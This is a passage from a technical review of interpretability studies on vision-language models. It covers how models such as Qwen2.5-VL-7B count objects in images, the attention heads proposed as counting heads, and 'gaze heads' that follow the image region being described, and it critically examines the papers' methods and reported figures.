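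In images, the background holds part of the count. With images of ten by ten patches, CountScope gave the right total a probability of 0.61 when it received the background patches and 0.42 when it received the patches with objects. With images of three by three patches, the probability was slightly higher for the object patches, at 0.48 against 0.44. The comparison is uneven because a ten by ten image with five objects has 95 background patches and only five object patches. Still, the results are consistent with how the encoder mixes information between patches. Drawing lines to divide the image into four regions, as a kind of separator like the commas in text, raised accuracy on images with 10 to 20 objects from 10.0 to 50.4 per cent.

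The CountScope readings support Hasani and colleagues' description of counting in images as a noisier version of counting in text. But the question came before the text lists, so the model could prepare to count, whereas an image normally comes before the question. When the text model also received the question last, it scored 0.10 to 0.16 on counting on from transferred items, below the 0.22 to 0.49 for images. The order of question and content may therefore explain as much of the difference as whether the content is text or an image.

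### From the image tokens to the answer

To see when the number appears, Hasani and colleagues transferred a token's vectors only up to a certain layer and let the model compute the rest. With nine items in the source, the numbers from one to nine became readable one after another between about layer 5 and layer 16 of 28. The team scaled each number's probabilities to their own maximum, so the result shows the order in which the numbers appear but not how strong each reading is. After the transfer, the remaining layers cannot access the source's other tokens, so a number that becomes readable only at layer 12 must depend on information the token received through attention in earlier layers.

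Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, studied the next step, when the answer stops depending on the image tokens. They took 5,184 pairs of images that showed the same kind of object in different numbers. At one layer at a time, they replaced all image-token vectors with those from the other image and recorded how often the model kept its original answer. It almost never did when they made the replacement in the early and middle layers, and it almost always did in the last ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the change came between about layers 18 and 22. After that, the text positions had everything they needed. (The patching by Che and colleagues points to a handover that begins somewhat earlier, at layer 15.)

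The models in this experiment were trained further on images with one to nine objects. One version learned to give the number directly, and the other learned to point, writing down the coordinates of every object before giving the number. In the direct version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the change came at later layers when there were more objects, which fits the finding that larger numbers need more layers. In the pointing version, it came at about the same layer for every count. Alghisi and colleagues suggest that pointing leads the model to form a more stable intermediate representation of the count.

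Their other experiments suggest a simpler reading of the patching results. Giving the pointing models the correct coordinates and a black image changed accuracy by at most 1.22 percentage points, while removing one pair of coordinates from the text lowered it by 82 to 94 points. These models evidently count the pairs they have written. The patching may therefore show when the models read locations from the image, and they may never form a total in the image tokens. A head that matters for direct counting may have no effect on the count in a model that points first, even if both models started from the same network.

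### Can the model use what a probe can read?

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, here the number of objects, from a model's internal vectors. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, trained linear probes on five vision-language models, using images of one to nine simple shapes on a black background. A probe could generally predict the count from the average of the encoder's output vectors. At the last layer of the backbone, a probe on the final token's vector was right nearly every time, but LLaVA-OneVision's own answers from the same vector were about 30 percentage points less accurate. The other models behaved similarly. Alghisi and colleagues conclude that most errors come from the output layer, the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, rather than from the layers before it.

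Che and colleagues object that images like these are too simple for probes to show anything. According to them, a linear probe can exceed 99 per cent accuracy before the model has even processed the input. It is easy to see how. Suppose an image has $n$ tokens, of which $y$ show an object and have the vector $o$, while the others show background and have the vector $b$. The average is then

$$\frac{y\,o + (n-y)\,b}{n} = b + \frac{y}{n}\,(o-b)$$

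By taking the average, the experimenter has already added up the objects. Each additional object moves the average by the same amount in the same direction, so a linear classifier can read $y$ from it.

The objection is strong against probes on averaged vectors, though not in every case. In PaliGemma 2, another of the five models, a probe on the encoder average reached only 51 per cent, while probes later in the backbone reached up to 99 per cent, so the backbone made the count easier to read. The objection is also weaker against a probe on the final token, because the model itself has to move the information there. But a single head that spreads its attention evenly over the image would be enough to put such an average at that position, whether or not any later layer uses it.

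The near-perfect result at the last layer may also depend on repeated layouts. The 17,496 test images consist of 729 layouts, each drawn with 24 different objects in turn. Alghisi and colleagues split the images into three parts, trained the probe on two and tested it on the third. Unless they kept all versions of a layout in the same part, the probe could have recognised arrangements it had already seen in another colour.

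El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained some probes to predict the true count and others to predict the model's upcoming answer. Both kinds usually worked well, and the true count became readable at earlier layers than the answer. The two kinds of probe relied on partly different directions in the model's vectors, and on nearly unrelated ones when the probes were nonlinear. The nonlinear result is weaker evidence than it seems that the model represents the two numbers separately, because two nonlinear probes trained on the same labels from different random starts may also rely on different directions.

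El-Shangiti and colleagues then tested whether the direction for the true count affects the answer. In the small model InternVL2-1B, they pushed the vector at the last position towards the true count and away from the model's own answer. On images with mixed shapes and colours, this raised accuracy from about 27 to about 46 per cent, while pushes in random directions did not help. The direction does therefore affect the answer, but the researchers had to know the right count to choose the push, so the gain doesn't show that the model had that count available.

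Che and colleagues make the same criticism of CountScope, but it applies only in part, because CountScope has no trained classifier that could learn to extract information the model cannot use. The model's own layers produce the number, and for larger counts they could not do so from vectors taken at the first few layers. The backbone apparently has to process any count information that a linear probe can read from the encoder's output before it can report the number.

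CountScope shows that the model can read a number from a token when the input contains almost nothing else, but the model might ignore that number in a normal run. The experiments that transfer items between full images are better evidence of whether the model uses the number, since the altered token competes with all the others. Hasani and colleagues ran them only on plain backgrounds. For photographs they report only the CountScope readings, which gave the matching number a probability of 0.38 on average and each other number 0.15. The simplicity of the images therefore limits how far the patching result generalises more than it weakens the evidence that the model uses the count.

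### Where a count goes wrong

A wrong count can begin in the encoder. In images of 560 by 560 pixels with few objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted correctly 33 per cent of the time when the objects were 14 pixels wide and 66 per cent when they were 28 pixels wide, the width of one image token. Doubling the width again added only three points. Hasani and colleagues attribute this pattern to larger objects providing clearer visual evidence, but a loss before or during the conversion into image tokens would produce the same pattern. If an object is missing from the tokens, no head in the backbone can restore it, so removing heads on such images reveals little about counting. It is therefore better to choose heads using images that the intact model counts correctly.

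The pointing models show errors that arise later, after the model has found the objects. On images with 10 to 18 objects, the pointing version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the right number of coordinate pairs in 95 per cent of cases, but then stated the right total in only 46 per cent. The extra training had stopped at nine objects, so the model may have failed to add up the pairs, or it may have learned to avoid larger numbers. Alghisi and colleagues do not separate these explanations.

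The most useful evidence about errors in the final mapping to a digit comes from retraining. In the 2025 study, Alghisi and colleagues retrained only the output layer of each model. They trained on new combinations of shape and colour in new positions, which also avoids the problem of repeated layouts. Average accuracy across the five models rose from 61.0 to 78.1 per cent, so the new output layer removed about 44 per cent of the errors. With training and testing on photographs, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 62.2 per cent, which removed only about 11 per cent of the errors. The output layer is clearly one source of mistakes on simple shapes, but these figures don't show that it is the main source, especially for photographs. A retrained output layer may also compensate for faults that arose earlier.

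If the final mapping is at fault, the model may give a wrong number even when the heads deliver the right one. Ranking heads by their direct contribution to the logits would then be misleading, because the ranking uses the same output matrix that maps the count to the wrong answer. If the fault lies in the transfer from image to text, the heads to test are those that act at the last position in the layers around the transfer, roughly 15 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The running count would depend on other heads, which act at the image positions from about layer 5 to layer 16. Replacing a head's output only at the last position would not affect that earlier counting, and replacing it at every position would not show whether the head was contributing to the count or to its transfer.

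## Attention heads identified as counting heads

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the heads that carry the count from the image to the answer must act in the layers where the answer stops depending on the image tokens. Che and colleagues first located these layers with pairs of dot images, then patched the backbone's heads one at a time. They report 43 heads that matter for counting and describe four types of head, based on what the heads attend to and which words their outputs resemble. The patching is good evidence that some of these heads affect the count, but the evidence for the four types is weaker because it comes mainly from a decoding method that can overstate how numerical a head is.

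### From the image tokens to the last position

The two images in each pair share a random seed, so a three-dot image and its five-dot partner have the same layout apart from the added dots. Che and colleagues ran the model on the five-dot image and saved its vectors. They then ran it on the three-dot image, replaced the vectors of one group of tokens at one layer with the saved ones, and checked whether the answer changed from "3" to "5". The overwrite rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes this way, and general damage to the model would not raise it.

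Che and colleagues used 100 pairs. Overwriting the image tokens had a strong and steady effect before layer 15. From layer 15 on, that effect fell sharply, while the effect of overwriting the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. They therefore place the transfer in layers 15 to 22. The image tokens would lose their effect at some point in any model, because the answer depends only on the last position once the final layer has run. The experiment shows at what depth this happens.

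Overwriting the general instruction or the user's question had almost no effect. The general instruction comes before the image, so its vectors are the same in both runs and overwriting them could not change the answer. The question comes after the image and could have carried the count, so its lack of effect suggests that the count reaches the last position without passing through the words of the question. The logit lens shows that, at the last position, the right number enters the ten highest-scoring tokens somewhere between layers 19 and 26 and reaches first place in the last two layers.

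As further support, Che and colleagues trained a small network, or probe, to predict the count from the average of the vectors of the tokens that show an object. They left out the background tokens, which matters because an average over the whole image adds up the objects by itself. The probe's accuracy was low in the early layers and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23. This fits the patching results less well than they suggest, because overwriting the image tokens stopped changing the answer in those same layers. The count in the object tokens may by then be a by-product that the model no longer uses.

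### Patching single heads

To test individual heads, Che and colleagues again used 100 pairs but replaced the output of one head at a time. A head's importance score is the change this causes in the logit difference between the two answers. They set the cut-off at 0.05 after looking at the distribution of scores, and 43 of the 784 heads (5.5 per cent) exceed it.

Three heads in layer 26 have the highest scores, at 0.801, 0.792 and 0.716, followed by a head in layer 18 at 0.521. The twentieth-highest score is only 0.054. Because the two images differ only in the added dots, a high score means that the head's output changes when the dots are added and that this change affects the answer.

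It is harder to tell how much a single head matters, because the scores are in logits and Che and colleagues do not give the full logit difference between the two runs. A score of 0.8 would be a large part of a difference of 2 but a small part of a difference of 12. The researchers also don't report how often patching one head changed the answer, or what happens when all 43 heads lose their normal output together. The scores therefore do not show that the model needs these heads to count. Other heads might compensate for their loss, as they did for the name movers in GPT-2 small.

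The paper reports that 43 heads score above 0.05, and its table gives the twentieth head a score of 0.054. The remaining 23 heads must therefore all score between 0.05 and 0.054, although the eighteenth, nineteenth and twentieth heads are about 0.01 apart. The table's caption also attributes the scores to head ablation, whereas the text describes patching. The table and the count of 43 may come from different experiments, which could explain both discrepancies.

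None of the top 20 heads lies below layer 16. The running count that Hasani and colleagues found at the image positions forms between about layers 5 and 16, so the heads that build it are mostly missing from this list. Each may have too small an effect to stand out. The test may also have missed them if Che and colleagues replaced a head's output only at the last position rather than at every position, which they do not specify.

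### Reading words from a head's output

To find out what the important heads contribute, Che and colleagues developed a method called HeadLens, which turns a head's output into a list of words. It starts from $a_{l,h}$, the vector that head *h* in layer *l* adds to the residual stream. One could multiply this vector by the model's output matrix $U$ directly, as the logit lens does, but vectors in earlier layers do not always use the same directions as the final one. HeadLens therefore first applies a translator, a linear map with a constant term:

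$$T_l(z) = F_l\,z + b_l \qquad\qquad \text{logits}_{l,h} = U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(T_l(a_{l,h})\big)$$

Norm is the model's own normalisation. The ten tokens with the highest logits are the head's reading. All heads in a layer share one translator, which Che and colleagues train on the sum of their outputs, $a_l = \sum_h a_{l,h}$. The training adjusts $F_l$ and $b_l$ so that the translated sum predicts the same next token as the whole model, whose final logits are $y$:

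$$\min_{F_l,\,b_l}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{Norm}(T_l(a_l))\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(y)\Big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The 28 translators have about 12.8 million parameters each. The training data for the main comparison were 2,000 images of coloured polygons, each with a question about how many polygons it showed.

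An earlier method, AttentionLens, trains a separate map for each of the 784 heads. Che and colleagues object that such a map will learn to predict the model's answer from almost any head, whether or not the head passes that information on. Their comparison on the polygon images supports this. Averaged over all heads, the top word from AttentionLens matched the model's answer in 40.5 per cent of cases, compared with 15.7 per cent for HeadLens.

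HeadLens has a milder form of the same problem. The translators learn from counting questions only, so the output they have to imitate is nearly always a number. A translator can go some way towards that goal by putting numbers into its constant term $b_l$, which does not depend on the image. The constant does little harm when the translator reads the whole layer, but HeadLens adds it again for every head:

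$$\sum_{h=1}^{28} T_l(a_{l,h}) = T_l(a_l) + 27\,b_l$$

A head that writes nothing would give $T_l(0) = b_l$, and the normalisation would scale this constant up to full size. Che and colleagues expect heads that contribute little to produce weak or incoherent readings, but after normalisation a reading no longer shows how strong the head's output was. They could check whether the constant alone produces numbers by decoding a vector of zeros in each layer. If it does, the same numbers in a head's reading would be little evidence of what the head does.

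Some of the published figures look like what a head would score if it listed the same single number for every image. For five of the top 20 heads, the right number is among the ten decoded words in 10 per cent of cases and is hardly ever the first. If ten counts are equally common, a head with one fixed number in its list would be right in exactly 10 per cent of cases. The average agreement of 15.7 per cent could also come largely from fixed guesses, if the model gives some answers more often than others.

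The constant cannot explain all the results. Heads in layer 1 decode to words for colours and shapes, so the translators do not turn every output into numbers. For the three leading heads in layer 26, the first decoded word is the right number in 53 to 77 per cent of cases, which no fixed list could achieve. AttentionLens identifies the same three heads, but it adds little independent support because it has the same training target. Patching also ranks these heads first, and it is independent because it involves no translator.

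Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, interpret heads without the translator. They describe a head's outputs on many inputs as a combination of a few vectors from the model's output matrix, each of which stands for one token. They choose these vectors one at a time to explain as much of the outputs as possible. For one head in layer 30 of the text model Mistral-7B, the method picks "9", "1", "3", "7" and "five". This suggests that the head writes numbers, but it may not count. Applying the method to the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B could show which readings can be reproduced without training on counting questions.

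### The four types of head

Che and colleagues sort heads by their importance scores, their attention and their HeadLens readings. The table lists seven of the top 20 heads. "L26H26" means head 26 in layer 26. The last two columns show how often the right number is among the ten decoded words and how often it comes first.

| Head | Importance | Attention on the image | Right number in top ten | Right number first |
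|---|---|---|---|---|
| L26H26 | 0.801 | 3.4% | 83% | 55% |
| L26H24 | 0.792 | 30.1% | 83% | 53% |
| L26H25 | 0.716 | 31.4% | 92% | 77% |
| L18H10 | 0.521 | 93.7% | 13% | 3% |
| L22H13 | 0.289 | 53.8% | 68% | 48% |
| L23H19 | 0.232 | 47.0% | 32% | 17% |
| L19H23 | 0.154 | 53.5% | 30% | 14% |

Cross-modal routing heads are supposed to move information from the image tokens to the text. The main text of the paper defines them as important heads that attend strongly to the image and decode to number words. Its example is L19H23, which attends to the dots and whose first decoded word is the Chinese word for "three". The appendix defines them as heads that place more than half of their attention on the image and do not directly encode numbers. L18H10 fits only the appendix definition. L19H23 is a poor example for either definition, since its first decoded word is the correct number in 14 per cent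 of cases, compared with 10 per cent for always guessing the same number.

L18H10 is probably the best candidate for a head that takes the count from the image, because it has a high score, acts in the right layers and gives the image nearly all its attention. Only 12.9 per cent of that attention goes to regions with objects, though this is more than the 3.8 per cent of the 144 image tokens that an average of 5.5 dots occupies. The head takes most of its input from the background, where Hasani and colleagues also found part of the count, so a name that suggests it looks from dot to dot would be misleading.

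The second type, counting aggregation heads, attend less to the image and read out the right number. L26H26 is the standard example. The appendix requires the first decoded word to be right in more than 10 per cent of cases, which is only slightly more than a constant answer achieves. L22H13 meets the appendix's numerical conditions for both types, since its first decoded word is right in 48 per cent of cases and more than half of its attention is on the image, so the difference between routing and aggregation seems to be a matter of degree.

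"Aggregation" is also a doubtful name for the three heads in layer 26, because they are unlikely to add up the objects. In most of the patching runs that succeed at all, the last position already holds enough information to determine the answer by layer 23. The heads in layer 26 act later and probably strengthen an existing count or turn it into a number word, much as the name movers in GPT-2 small copy a name into the answer. The first word decoded from L26H25 is right in 77 per cent of cases, about as often as the model itself on dot images (76 per cent), as one would expect if the head passes on a finished answer, including many of its mistakes. An experimenter could test this by using path patching to change only what the heads in layer 26 receive from those in layers 16 to 22.

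Visual grounding heads, the third type, are mostly in layer 1 and decode to words for colours and shapes. None of the top 20 heads is in that layer, so the importance scores from Che and colleagues are not evidence that these heads are part of counting, though Che and colleagues may be right that early heads extract visual features.

The last type consists of two "awareness" heads. L26H8 decodes to "1" whenever an object is present, which Che and colleagues interpret as detecting that something exists. But all the dot images they describe contain at least one dot, so the results would look the same if the head always wrote "1". The other head, L23H19, gives "no" and "unnecessary" for a single dot and mixes digits with Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" when there are many. Che and colleagues conclude that it estimates the difficulty of the task, but they don't test this with an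 intervention, such as making the dots harder to see while keeping their number fixed and checking whether the words change.

The paper also gives two different figures for how often L23H19's first decoded word is right, 32.9 per cent in the main text and 17 per cent in the table. The higher figure may come from the neighbouring column of the table, where the right number is in the top ten in 32 per cent of cases. The main text counts L23H19 among the best aggregation heads, but with 17 per cent it ranks eighth among the top 20.

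### Heads that share keys and values

The three leading heads, L26H24, L26H25 and L26H26, probably share one set of keys and values, so they are less separate than their table rows suggest. In grouped-query attention, each set usually serves consecutive heads, and under that arrangement heads 21 to 27 share one. All three heads would then read the same 128-number value vector from any given token. Each head has its own query, so they can still attend to different tokens, and L26H26 pays much less attention to the image than the other two.

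Other important heads also cluster in groups that share keys and values. The top 20 use only 11 sets of keys and values, whereas 20 heads drawn at random, with the same number from each layer, would use about 16 on average. A head's importance for counting therefore seems to depend partly on the keys and values it shares with its neighbours, and the 43 heads are probably not all independent of one another.

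Shared keys and values do not explain everything, since heads 21, 22, 23 and 27 in layer 26 use the same ones as the three leading heads but do not appear in the top 20. These four heads would make good controls. Comparing them with the leading heads could show whether the effect depends on the leading heads' particular queries and output matrices, or whether any strong change to this group's output would produce it.

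### The same tests in other models

Che and colleagues repeated the layer-wise patching on Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two showed the same shift from the image tokens to the last prompt token. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they also patched single heads and found that the important ones are mostly in the middle layers and attend strongly to the image. They don't list the heads or report HeadLens readings for this model, so it is unclear whether Qwen3-VL-8B has anything like the three late heads in layer 26.

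In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens lose their effect as in the other models, but the count then appears at the first generated token instead of the last prompt token. Che and colleagues suspect that training left the usual route underdeveloped. A simpler explanation is that LLaVA writes a space as a separate token before a digit, as models with a Llama tokeniser often do. If so, the last prompt token has to produce only the space, and the model would be doing the same thing as the others one token later.

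The most important heads in LLaVA are in layers 14 and 22 of 32. The right number appears in HeadLens's top ten in at most 1.6 per cent of cases in any LLaVA layer, compared with a peak of 11 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA counts dots poorly, so there may be little counting to find. The appendix describes Qwen's numerical signal as absent until layer 22, but the table of heads shows the right number in L19H23's top ten in 30 per cent of cases. Averaging over 28 heads can hide one such head, but "absent" is too strong, and the main example of a routing head also comes from a layer before 22.

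### Training the model to count better

If the identified heads do most of the counting, training that strengthens them should improve the models' accuracy. Che and colleagues trained the models on 8,000 images of dots and polygons and tested them on other kinds of images. They started with ordinary fine-tuning of the attention layers on the right answers. They then added a regulariser, which is an extra training term that rewards attention to the objects. Finally, they changed the "temperature" of the counting heads, which should make their attention more selective. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B after each addition. SynReal consists of photorealistic images from an image generator, and PixMo-Count consists of real images.

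| Version | SynReal | PixMo-Count |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.48% | 58.79% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.78% | 61.67% |
| With the regulariser | 82.34% | 63.32% |
| With the change to the heads | 84.83% | 64.15% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which affects every layer and uses no knowledge of which heads matter, accounts for 6.3 of the 11.35 points gained on SynReal and slightly more than half of the gain on PixMo-Count. The remaining 5.05 points on SynReal correspond to about nine of the set's 180 images. Che and colleagues averaged over three training runs, which reduces the chance variation between runs but does not add test images.

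The regulariser does not single out the counting heads either, because it compares the positions of the objects with the average attention of all 28 heads in a layer. In this model it acts on layers 2 and 18 to 22, so it does not act on the three leading heads, which are in layer 26. Its gains are evidence that attention to objects helps in those layers, or at least does no harm, but any head in them may be responsible.

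Only the last step acts on particular heads. It multiplies a head's attention scores, before the softmax, by

$$\beta_h = \alpha\,\gamma_h, \qquad \alpha = 1.2,$$

where $\gamma_h$ is the head's importance score. A multiplier above 1 concentrates attention on fewer tokens, and one below 1 spreads it out. With the published scores, the multiplier would be 0.96 for L26H26 and 0.06 for the twentieth head, so the change would spread attention instead of concentrating it. Che and colleagues also write that $\alpha = 1$ leaves attention unchanged, which is true only if $\gamma_h$ is 1. They presumably rescaled the scores first, but the paper does not explain how.

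Besides the temperature change, the last row of the table may include a second change that strengthens the outputs of the important heads. Its scores on three general benchmarks match those in the appendix for the two changes combined. With the temperature change alone, two of the three scores are slightly lower. Some of the last 2.49 points on SynReal may therefore come from the stronger outputs.

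The additional tests in the appendix do not include a comparison with random heads. Che and colleagues apply the regulariser to one layer at a time and try three values of $\alpha$, but they always change the attention of the heads they had identified. They also evaluate these variants on general benchmarks instead of counting. The average score on those benchmarks rises from 59.45 to 59.55 at $\alpha = 1.2$. Because they don't apply the regulariser to other heads in the same layers, it is unclear whether the counting heads respond differently from any others.

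One random set of heads would not settle this. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) redirected the attention of random sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B towards the part of an image with the right answer or towards a wrong part, and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. For sets drawn from the same layers, the change ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a single draw could have made almost any chosen set look good or bad. These were not counting heads, but the temperature change also acts on attention, so a comparison would need many random sets there too.

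As a control for the type of training, Che and colleagues also trained the model to name colours and shapes. This lowered its average on the general benchmarks by 0.3 points, while training on counting raised it by 1.54. The comparison is not exact, because the two procedures also differed in the number of images and in which parts of the network they changed. At best, it shows that training on counting helps more than training on naming colours and shapes. It does not show that the 43 heads are responsible for the benefit.

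The gains in counting carry over to larger numbers of dots. After training on images with one to ten dots, Qwen3-VL-8B counted correctly in 48.16 per cent of images with 11 to 20 dots, up from 35.00 per cent, and in 18.27 per cent of those with 21 to 30, up from 10.42 per cent. A better test of the heads would train only the identified ones in one version of the model and an equal number of random heads from the same layers in other versions, all on the same images. Clearly larger gains from training the identified heads would support the patching results.

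### Other tests of counting heads

No other study appears to have repeated the patching on the heads that Che and colleagues list. The closest test in the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, came a few months earlier in *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each head to classify the step the model was carrying out, such as object recognition or "math reasoning", which includes counting, arithmetic and comparison. The heads that stood out for mathematics were spread over the whole network, while the important heads in Che and colleagues' study are concentrated from layer 16 upwards. The two results need not conflict, because "math reasoning" is much broader than counting and a probe can succeed on a head that has no effect on the answer.

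Jiang and colleagues also reduced the outputs of the selected heads almost to zero. In the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reducing the top tenth of heads for mathematics lowered the share of correct answers, as scored by a judge model, to 0 per cent, compared with 65.85 per cent when the same number of random heads were reduced. A model that had lost only its ability to calculate should still guess correctly sometimes, so a score of zero suggests that it could no longer give usable answers at all. Jiang and colleagues do not describe matching the random heads by layer, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the layers the selected heads are in.

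Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether counting in images and counting in text use the same heads. They trained a tiny model to count black stones on a Go board and letters in a text, then removed heads one after another and kept those it needed for the right answer. The heads for the two tasks did not overlap in 73.58 per cent of 6,400 cases, which they take as evidence for separate mechanisms. But the language part of the model has only two layers with two heads each. If one head were enough for each task, picking a head at random for each would give different heads 75 per cent of the time, close to the observed figure. They did not repeat this test in Qwen3-VL-32B, the large model in which they checked their other results.

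Most other recent work on counting does not examine single heads. El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the whole vector at the last prompt position, and *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a benchmark with 10,800 artificial images, relies on probes and leaves interventions to future work. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports, for text, the kind of comparison missing for images. In a small model with 32 heads, intervening on one head lowered counting accuracy from 95 to 45 per cent, while intervening on each of three control heads in the same layer left accuracy between 79 and 94 per cent. The results for the control heads still differ by up to 15 points, three times the difference on SynReal between ordinary fine-tuning and the full method of Che and colleagues.

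## Attention heads that follow the region being described

To describe an image, a model has to attend to different parts of it in turn. Gandikota and Bau found heads in Qwen3-VL-8B whose attention moves to the part being described, which they call gaze heads. When they forced these heads to attend to another part of the image, the model usually described that part instead. This is good evidence that gaze heads can control a description, but it doesn't show whether the model needs them to describe an image.

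### Finding the heads with comic strips

Comic strips have clear boundaries between panels, so an experimenter can tell which panel a head should attend to at a given word. This is harder in a photograph, where the boundaries between regions are often unclear. Gandikota and Bau joined six consecutive comic panels into one wide image and used 500 such strips to find the heads. They tested the heads on another 500 strips made with an image generator, in which each panel shows a different action in a different setting and contains no text.

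Gandikota and Bau first tested whole layers. They put a random letter on each panel of a comic and asked the model for the letter on a particular panel, such as the second. Adding "Read the comic in reverse" to the prompt makes the model count from the right. They averaged the change this causes in the residual stream and added it to runs with the normal prompt, one layer at a time. The model switched to the reversed answer only when they added the change at layers 20 to 28. The same method worked in 91.3 per cent of cases for the reverse order but in only about 40 per cent for other panel orders, although the model follows any order that the prompt spells out. One direction per order therefore could not explain how the model finds a panel, so they turned to single heads.

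For each strip, they asked six questions of the form "What is happening in the *k*-th panel from the left?" and recorded how much attention each head paid to each panel from the last position of the prompt. If $A_{k,j}$ is a head's total attention to panel *j* when the question is about panel *k*, averaged over the strips, then

$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

The score uses raw attention rather than dividing by the head's total attention to the image. With that division, a head that gave the image only 0.1 per cent of its attention would get a perfect score as long as all of it went to the correct panel.

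The raw attention score also has a drawback, because it does not subtract attention to the wrong panels. The three heads in this table are invented.

| Head | Attention to the panel asked about | Attention to each other panel | Gaze score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the whole strip | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Follows the question | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Follows the question but hardly uses the image | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

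A head that ignores the question can still rank highly, but it can't score above 1/6, or about 0.17, because its attention to the six panels adds up to at most 1. Most heads in Qwen3-VL-8B score 0.05 or less and a few score above 0.5, so the leading heads must follow the question. Heads near the end of the list may just attend strongly to images, whatever the question. Subtracting each head's average attention to the other five panels from its score would separate these heads from the ones that follow the question.

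Gandikota and Bau took the 100 heads with the highest scores, most of them in layers 20 to 28. They chose 100 because redirection worked best with that number. They then asked the model to describe all the panels in order, without further questions. These heads attended to the first panel while the model described it, then moved to the next within a few tokens of the text doing so. When the researchers asked for the reverse order, the attention moved from right to left, so the heads do not just scan the strip in a fixed direction. A random set of 100 heads showed no such pattern. The researchers present this evidence as plots and do not quantify how closely attention and text agree.

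*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) gives some independent support. It identifies 32 gaze heads in its own task, and 23 of them are on the published list of 100, compared with about three expected by chance. The heads it assigns to other steps, such as binding an object to its place, are mostly not on the list, so the gaze score seems to find the heads for one step of the process.

### Forcing the heads to attend to another panel

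To redirect a head, Gandikota and Bau add a number δ to its attention scores for the chosen panel and subtract δ from its scores for the other panels, before the softmax. They leave the scores for text tokens as they are. The new weights are then proportional to

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} \;\propto\; \begin{cases} e^{\delta}A_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ is in the chosen panel} \\ e^{-\delta}A_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ is in another panel} \\ A_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ is a text token} \end{cases}$$

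They write that this leaves attention to text untouched, which is true of the scores but not of the weights after the softmax. Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to each panel and 0.4 to the text. With δ = 1, the chosen panel gets 0.32 and the text 0.47. With δ = 10, the chosen panel gets more than 0.999 and the text almost nothing. The main experiments use δ = 10,000, which shifts the heads' attention to a different panel but also moves it away from the text, so the image gets much more attention than usual.

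In the first test, the model has to name the main event in the strip. Without intervention, it usually summarises the whole strip. In the second, it has to describe what is happening in "this panel" without being told which one. With the 100 gaze heads redirected to a chosen panel, a judge model matched the answer to that panel in 83.1 per cent of 3,000 cases in the first test and 79.4 per cent in the second. Random guessing would give 16.7 per cent.

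With a much weaker change, δ = 1, redirection still worked in 33.2 per cent of cases in the first test, compared with 4.5 per cent for random heads. This is better evidence of what the heads do in normal operation, because at this setting they keep much of their attention on the text. At full strength, four other wordings of the question gave between 64.7 and 80.3 per cent. The headline figure therefore comes from the most favourable wording, but the effect is large with all of them.

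Redirecting 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6 per cent, and redirecting all 1,152 heads gave 0.9 per cent. The second result is unsurprising because most heads attend almost entirely to text, and if every head attends only to one panel, none can pass on the question or the words the model has already written.

The result for random heads is harder to interpret. An answer nearly identical to the one without intervention counts as a miss, so an intervention with no effect would score 0 per cent instead of 16.7 per cent. An intervention that turns the text into nonsense would also score 0. Random heads scored 0.0 per cent in Qwen2-VL-7B, which Gandikota and Bau attribute to nonsense in almost every answer. A low score may therefore mean either that the chosen heads don't affect which panel the model describes or that they carry text the model needs.

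The choice of control heads also affects the result. When Gandikota and Bau drew them from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores, redirection succeeded in 38.6 per cent of cases. This is far below 83.1 per cent, but it shows that heads with little sign of tracking can also redirect a description to a panel if all their attention goes there.

### Switching panels in the middle of a description

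Both tests redirect the heads while the model processes the prompt and while it writes the answer. An earlier study, *What's in the Image?* by Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), found that the positions of a prompt such as "describe the image" store general information about the image. The model could use this information to write a surprisingly detailed description even when the generated words had no direct access to the image tokens. Finer details of an object came directly from the image tokens in its region. Redirecting heads during the prompt could therefore change the stored information, and the new answer might depend little on where the heads attend during writing.

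Another of Gandikota and Bau's experiments avoids this problem. They redirected the heads only during writing and switched to a new panel every 50 tokens, in an order that never put a panel in its usual place. The order of the panels in the text correlated at 0.87 with the order they had set. A second judge, which was given the whole text but not the schedule, gave a correlation of 0.59 and matched 71.1 per cent of the segments to the intended panel. When they redirected random heads instead, it matched 16.4 per cent, and the descriptions ran almost perfectly from left to right.

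The gaze heads can change which part of the image the model describes, but they do not determine the text alone. The model kept numbering its descriptions "1, 2, 3" while their content followed the redirected heads. Its earlier words also affected the content. In one example, it had just described a school of fish when the heads moved to a polar scene, and it then mentioned "a school of icebergs".

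### Redirection in photographs

Gandikota and Bau also tested the attention heads from the comic-strip experiment on COCO, a collection of photographs with a labelled box around each object. They redirected the heads to one object's box and asked the model for the main object "in this part of the image", without saying which part.

| Size of the object | Number of cases | Gaze heads | Random heads | Difference |
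|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8,897 | 80.3% | 36.6% | 43.7 points |
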